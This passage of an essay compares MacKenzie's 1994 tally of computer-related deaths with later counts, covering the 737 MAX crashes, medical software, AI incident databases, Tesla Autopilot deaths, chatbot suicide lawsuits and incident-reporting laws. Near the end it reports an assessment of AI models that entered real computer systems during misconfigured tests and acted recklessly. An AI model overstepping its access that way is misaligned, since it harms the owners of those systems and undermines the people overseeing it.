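But the investigations do not show that Boeing left out safeguards because its engineers had come to trust software. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, put much of the blame on management and weak oversight. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over its regulator among the report's five main factors. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to keep costs down and stay on schedule. A company under such pressure may drop a safeguard whatever its engineers believe about computers. Boeing also counted on pilots to correct a malfunction, so it overestimated people at least as much as it overestimated the software.

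The case also has no obvious place among MacKenzie's three causes. The sensor gave a false reading, the software acted on it as designed, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). This supports MacKenzie's suggestion that many computer-related deaths result from several interacting failures. Two crashes of one aircraft model don't give a rate, so they can't show whether computers in general became more dangerous after 1992.

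### Later counts

Nobody appears to have repeated MacKenzie's whole count. Neumann kept adding cases to his index after 1992, but its brief entries are not a count of deaths. The official data MacKenzie wanted did not appear either. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, wrote that no government agency had the job of recording fatal accidents related to software. Later researchers have produced partial counts and estimates, which differ enormously.

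The broadest comes from Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014), in *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*. They searched three news archives for English-language articles published between January 1980 and July 2012 that contained the word "glitch". They chose this word because 60 per cent of the sampled articles containing it concerned software, compared with 11 per cent for "bug", which more often meant an insect or an illness. The search found 386,381 articles, which a program grouped into 58,577 stories. They read 6,705 of these stories and found that 3,977 were about software problems. Of those, 47 reported deaths, totalling at least 1,691.

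From this sample, Ko and colleagues estimated that the news had reported about 15,000 deaths blamed partly on software since 1980. That is probably too high for the stories they collected. They included the stories with six or more articles, but only a random sample of the rest. Accidents that kill many people usually get wide coverage, so the stories they did not read probably contained fewer deaths on average. On the other hand, they missed every report that did not use the word "glitch".

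The 1,691 deaths are a firmer figure, but they depend on journalists' accounts of the causes. The study counted systems that were hard to use as software problems, so its figure is more comparable to MacKenzie's total of 1,100 than to his 30 deaths from software errors. The two totals cannot simply be added, because the periods overlap and both counts include Dhahran. The share of stories that reported deaths rose over time, but not by a statistically significant amount.

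The death counts in medicine are larger, and the causes are even less certain. The National Research Council reported that an American government database recorded almost 30,000 deaths from medical device failures between 1985 and 2005. A separate study attributed 7.7 per cent of device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software. Multiplying the two figures gives about 2,300 deaths, but this assumes that software caused the same share of deaths as of recalls, which nobody has shown. Jackson said it was unclear how many of the deaths involved software. Even for the Therac-25, one of the best-documented cases, the council reported "more than five deaths", while MacKenzie had counted two.

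Thomas and Thimbleby estimated that computer defects were involved in 880 deaths a year in English hospitals, a rate that would approach MacKenzie's worldwide total every 15 months. They based this on another estimate rather than counting deaths. They took a figure of 440,000 hospital deaths a year to which preventable errors contribute in the United States, scaled it down to 88,000 for the smaller population of the United Kingdom, and assumed that computer defects were involved in 1 per cent of those.

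Thomas and Thimbleby called the 1 per cent figure conservative, but the studies they cited put the share of reported incidents or medication errors related to computers anywhere from 0.2 to 25 per cent. Applied to 88,000 deaths, those shares would give between 176 and 22,000 a year. The 88,000 figure is uncertain as well. The official British reporting system recorded only 10,800 events a year that caused serious harm or death, although Thomas and Thimbleby thought many went unreported.

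Thomas and Thimbleby also cited a study that had the exposure data and the comparison MacKenzie lacked. Han and colleagues compared deaths among children in a hospital before and after it introduced a new computer system. The death rate rose from 2.8 per cent (39 of 1,394 patients) to 6.6 per cent (36 of 548). Thomas and Thimbleby acknowledged that the way this particular system was set up may have been at fault. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out other changes at the hospital as the cause.

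## Comparing deaths in AI incidents with the 1994 figures

Nobody writing about AI incidents appears to have used MacKenzie's count as a baseline. The closest comparison is in the essay *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023), which discusses the same kind of accident without using his numbers. It argues that recent deaths involving AI and robots are no different from earlier ones, in which industrial robots malfunctioned and killed operators who were trying to help.

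MacKenzie's figures can be compared with deaths in AI incidents in one respect. AI systems run on programmable electronics, so an accidental death in which an AI system was causally important would also have met his definition.

### Databases built from the news

MacKenzie worked from one newsletter, but a researcher today can use several databases. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), a paper about the database, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, an event can enter the database before anyone has established what caused it. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that there are no clear lines around AI or the harm it causes indirectly, so the editors accept or reject reports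 under a growing set of rules. MacKenzie had the same difficulty deciding which deaths were computer-"related", and he also decided case by case.

The database also shares the main weakness of his source. Its contributors collect incidents by hand from the news, and critics have said this limits what anyone can learn from it about why systems fail. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, accepted that the database had fallen short of its original mission for this reason, but found the reports useful for studying how companies and lawmakers respond.

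News reports often leave out basic facts. Researchers labelled one set of 100 incidents for the AI Incident Database. They judged 72 to be accidents and four to be deliberate or expected, and could not tell for the other 24. They found that 41 had caused harm and 15 were near misses, but could not establish whether the remaining 44 had caused any harm.

### Tuovinen's survey

The nearest modern counterpart to MacKenzie's count is Lauri Tuovinen's *Death by AI*, a paper for a technology ethics conference in November 2025. Tuovinen, who works at the University of Oulu in Finland, knew of no earlier work with the same aim and did not mention MacKenzie.

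Tuovinen searched three collections for fatal and near-fatal incidents. The AI Incident Database had about 1,000 incidents at the time. The AIAAIC Repository also covers algorithms and automation that are not AI. The third collection, run by the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries), uses AI to find and classify incidents in news articles. Tuovinen searched the first two for "death" and related words such as "fatal", "kill" and "suicide", used the OECD's label for incidents involving death, and then sorted the results into five categories.

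| Category | Incidents found | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | More than 50 | Cars with automated driving (well over 30), military uses (about 15), industrial and surgical robots |
| Essential services | Not stated | Gunfire detection, identity checks for welfare, ranking of liver transplant patients |
| Hazardous guidance | Not stated | Navigation directions, an AI-written guide to picking mushrooms |
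| Algorithmic recommendations | Not stated | Social media posts that allegedly influenced suicides and terrorist attacks |
| Conversational agents | Not stated | Two suicides, an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II |

The survey gives no overall total, and its figures are for incidents, not deaths. The figure for robots is too high as a count of AI incidents because many of the cases involved no AI. Industrial robots usually follow ordinary programs, and surgeons control surgical robots remotely. Most of the car crashes involved Teslas, often with no clear evidence that Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was on.

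MacKenzie would have excluded more of these incidents. He left out deaths from weapons that worked as intended, and in almost all the military cases a person decided to attack. He counted only deaths, so he would also have excluded near misses, such as the case of the family who went to hospital after reportedly using the mushroom guide.

Tuovinen called the findings tentative and the search incomplete, and acknowledged that other researchers might have grouped the incidents differently. Tuovinen also warned that a few reports cannot prove that social media algorithms cause deaths. The survey is a good guide to the ways AI might contribute to a death, but it doesn't provide a death count to compare with MacKenzie's 1,100.

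### Deaths linked to driver assistance

The best records concern cars that steer and control their own speed while a driver supervises. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report serious crashes involving these systems. Lambert (2026) explained in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 crashes, about 85 per cent of the industry's total, but most were not fatal.

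Tesla withholds the description of what happened in 99.9 per cent of its reports, calling it confidential business information. Lambert has been matching the reports to news stories by place, time and vehicle. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) described one case in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes in November 2026, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Tesla reported that the system was on in these cases, but that does not establish that the system caused the crashes.

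The most complete list, Tesla Deaths' unofficial *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, counted 65 deaths linked to Autopilot up to October 2025. Two of them involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system. The count includes both confirmed cases and cases where someone only claimed that Autopilot was on.

Official findings are fewer. NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), including one into a June 2026 crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home in Texas. Opening an investigation does not establish the cause of a crash. But when NHTSA closed a broader investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla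 one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a death in a 2019 crash.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Chatbots have only been alleged to cause deaths. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed the court records up to 25 October 2026 and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

The case that went furthest concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies in 2024, alleging that its companion chatbot app had caused his death. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, which let the two sides start gathering evidence but did not establish that the claims were true. The parties then settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a trial.

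More cases are pending. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another case, in which a mother alleges that the design of OpenAI's chatbot led to her daughter's death. Florida and at least six other states have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. Adding up such cases would count accusations, and the total could rise because more families had found lawyers.

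### MacKenzie's categories applied to AI

In March 2018 a car that Uber was testing in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Her death was accidental, and a computer was driving. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the computer first failed to identify her, then classified her as another car, and recognised a woman with a bicycle only at the last second. It was not allowed to take evasive action, so it handed control to the operator, who was not paying attention.

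The computer was therefore an important cause of the death, though not the only one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety management. MacKenzie would probably have classed the death as a human-computer interaction problem, because the car was safe only if an operator with little to do never stopped watching the road.

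The computer's failure to recognise Herzberg is harder to classify. Both software errors in MacKenzie's count were mistakes that an engineer could find in a program, such as the time conversion missing from one place in the Patriot's code. A system that learns to recognise objects from examples may contain no such mistake and still misread what is in front of it, because it learned too little from its examples about people pushing bicycles.

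Ordinary software can also be dangerous without containing a mistake of this kind. According to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a discussion of research on the subject, the software in almost all software-related aerospace accidents behaved as designed, but the design was unsafe. Someone had still chosen that behaviour, in a way that nobody chooses the behaviour a system learns.

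"Software error" could be widened to include any behaviour the developers did not want. But the figure of 30 deaths would then no longer be comparable, so someone would have to reclassify the 1994 cases under the new definition. Adding a separate category for undesirable learned behaviour would leave MacKenzie's three causes unchanged.

The death of Garcia's son raises a different problem, because suicide is a deliberate act and a coroner would not call it an accident. MacKenzie used the word more loosely. His table includes the two airliners that armed forces shot down, and a case from about 1983 in which a woman in West Germany killed her daughter after a wrong medical diagnosis that a report blamed on "computer error". He rated the evidence for that case as very poor and did not assign it to any of his three causes, but he kept it in the table even though the killing was deliberate. By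 that precedent, a suicide could count if a chatbot contributed to it by behaving in a way its makers did not intend.

The court never decided whether the chatbot was causally important. Judging by how MacKenzie treated other cases that nobody had investigated thoroughly, he would probably have included this one and rated the evidence as poor. A modern count could include such cases with the same rating, provided they had a separate subtotal.

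Even if Garcia's allegations were true, the cause would be hard to classify. Moen notes that the judge distinguished defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, from the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is a design decision, the chatbot's replies are largely learned behaviour, and a teenager's attachment to a chatbot is human-computer interaction. MacKenzie's interaction category is broad enough to cover all three, so it is a poor guide to what the company should have changed.

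The same gap appears in a case where nobody died. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, describes models that entered real computer systems during tests. People had misconfigured the tests, and the models had behaved recklessly. The misconfiguration fits under human-computer interaction, much like a wrong input. The recklessness was neither a hardware failure nor an ordinary programming mistake, and if it were also counted as interaction, the figures would not show that the models had done anything wrong.

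### What has to match

The 65 deaths on the Tesla Deaths list equal about 6 per cent of MacKenzie's 1,100. The two totals differ in almost every important way, so the smaller number is not good evidence that AI has been much safer than earlier computers.

The counts cover different periods. MacKenzie's first well-documented death was in 1978, so his tally spans about 15 years, while the Tesla Deaths list of crashes begins in 2013. A few years can change the total greatly when single accidents kill hundreds of people. If MacKenzie had stopped at the end of 1987, he would have missed Iran Air flight 655 and the Strasbourg crash, which together killed 377.

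MacKenzie's count also covers every kind of programmable electronic system, whereas the 65 deaths involve one company's driver-assistance systems. The modern equivalent of his total would be all recent computer-related accidental deaths, with or without AI, including the 346 in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. MacKenzie also counted a death only if the computer was causally important, but Tesla Deaths lists crashes whether or not the Tesla or its driver was at fault.

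MacKenzie depended on what English-language newspapers chose to print, while American carmakers now have to report fatal crashes, so a modern count would probably find a larger share of the deaths. However, NHTSA warns that manufacturers differ in how well their cars can record whether a system was on, so a company with better records may appear to have more crashes. The regulator has also narrowed its rules. Consumer Reports pointed out that companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing. This makes crash counts harder to compare over time, but it should not affect death counts, because companies must still report deaths.

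Finally, neither total accounts for exposure. Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives 16,750 American road deaths for the first half of 2026, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles driven, which implies about 1.64 trillion miles. Calculating a similar rate for driver assistance would require the miles driven with the system on, and a fair comparison would also require the death rate for ordinary driving on the same kinds of road. Lambert believes that Tesla drivers use these systems for more miles than other companies' customers, so Tesla's large share of the reports does not by itself show that its cars are more dangerous.

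When very many people use a chatbot, some of them will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. To find out whether chatbots add to these deaths, a researcher would need to compare the suicide rate among users with the rate among similar people who did not use chatbots.

### Official data collection

MacKenzie wanted official data from all industries collected in one place because he thought computers bring similar dangers wherever people use them. For example, operators struggle to form an accurate picture of what complex software is doing. A lesson from a hospital might therefore help an airline, but only if someone looked at incidents from both.

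He also cited evidence that independent data collection in itself makes systems safer. He wrote that it works best when people can report near misses as well as accidents, in confidence and without blame, and when the results reach those who can use them. His model was civil aviation, which is also the model for the AI Incident Database. The database partly credits shared accident records for an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970. MacKenzie also welcomed a British Computer Society proposal for a register of safety-related computer systems, with compulsory reporting of faults.

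The Milwaukee Independent reported that no international mechanism exists to record, investigate or count AI-related deaths. Work on definitions has progressed further. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, as summarised by Globaia, includes any event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to a death.

Legal duties to report still depend heavily on the sector. In the United States, NHTSA's order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with automated driving features (IIHS, 2026), and it does not apply to chatbots or hospital software.

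The European Union's AI Act covers more sectors. Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, within ten days if someone has died. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Since August 2025 the Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

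The Act leaves much of the old division between industries in place. Cars fall under separate vehicle rules, so Article 73 would not cover a death like Herzberg's. Deaths involving AI in medical devices are reported through the existing system for those devices. A European researcher who wanted a single total would still have to combine records from several regulators.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of very large models, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term includes loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, but it doesn't obviously include a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The state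 keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, much as MacKenzie recommended.

Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell the state each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. They do not have to report how many users died.
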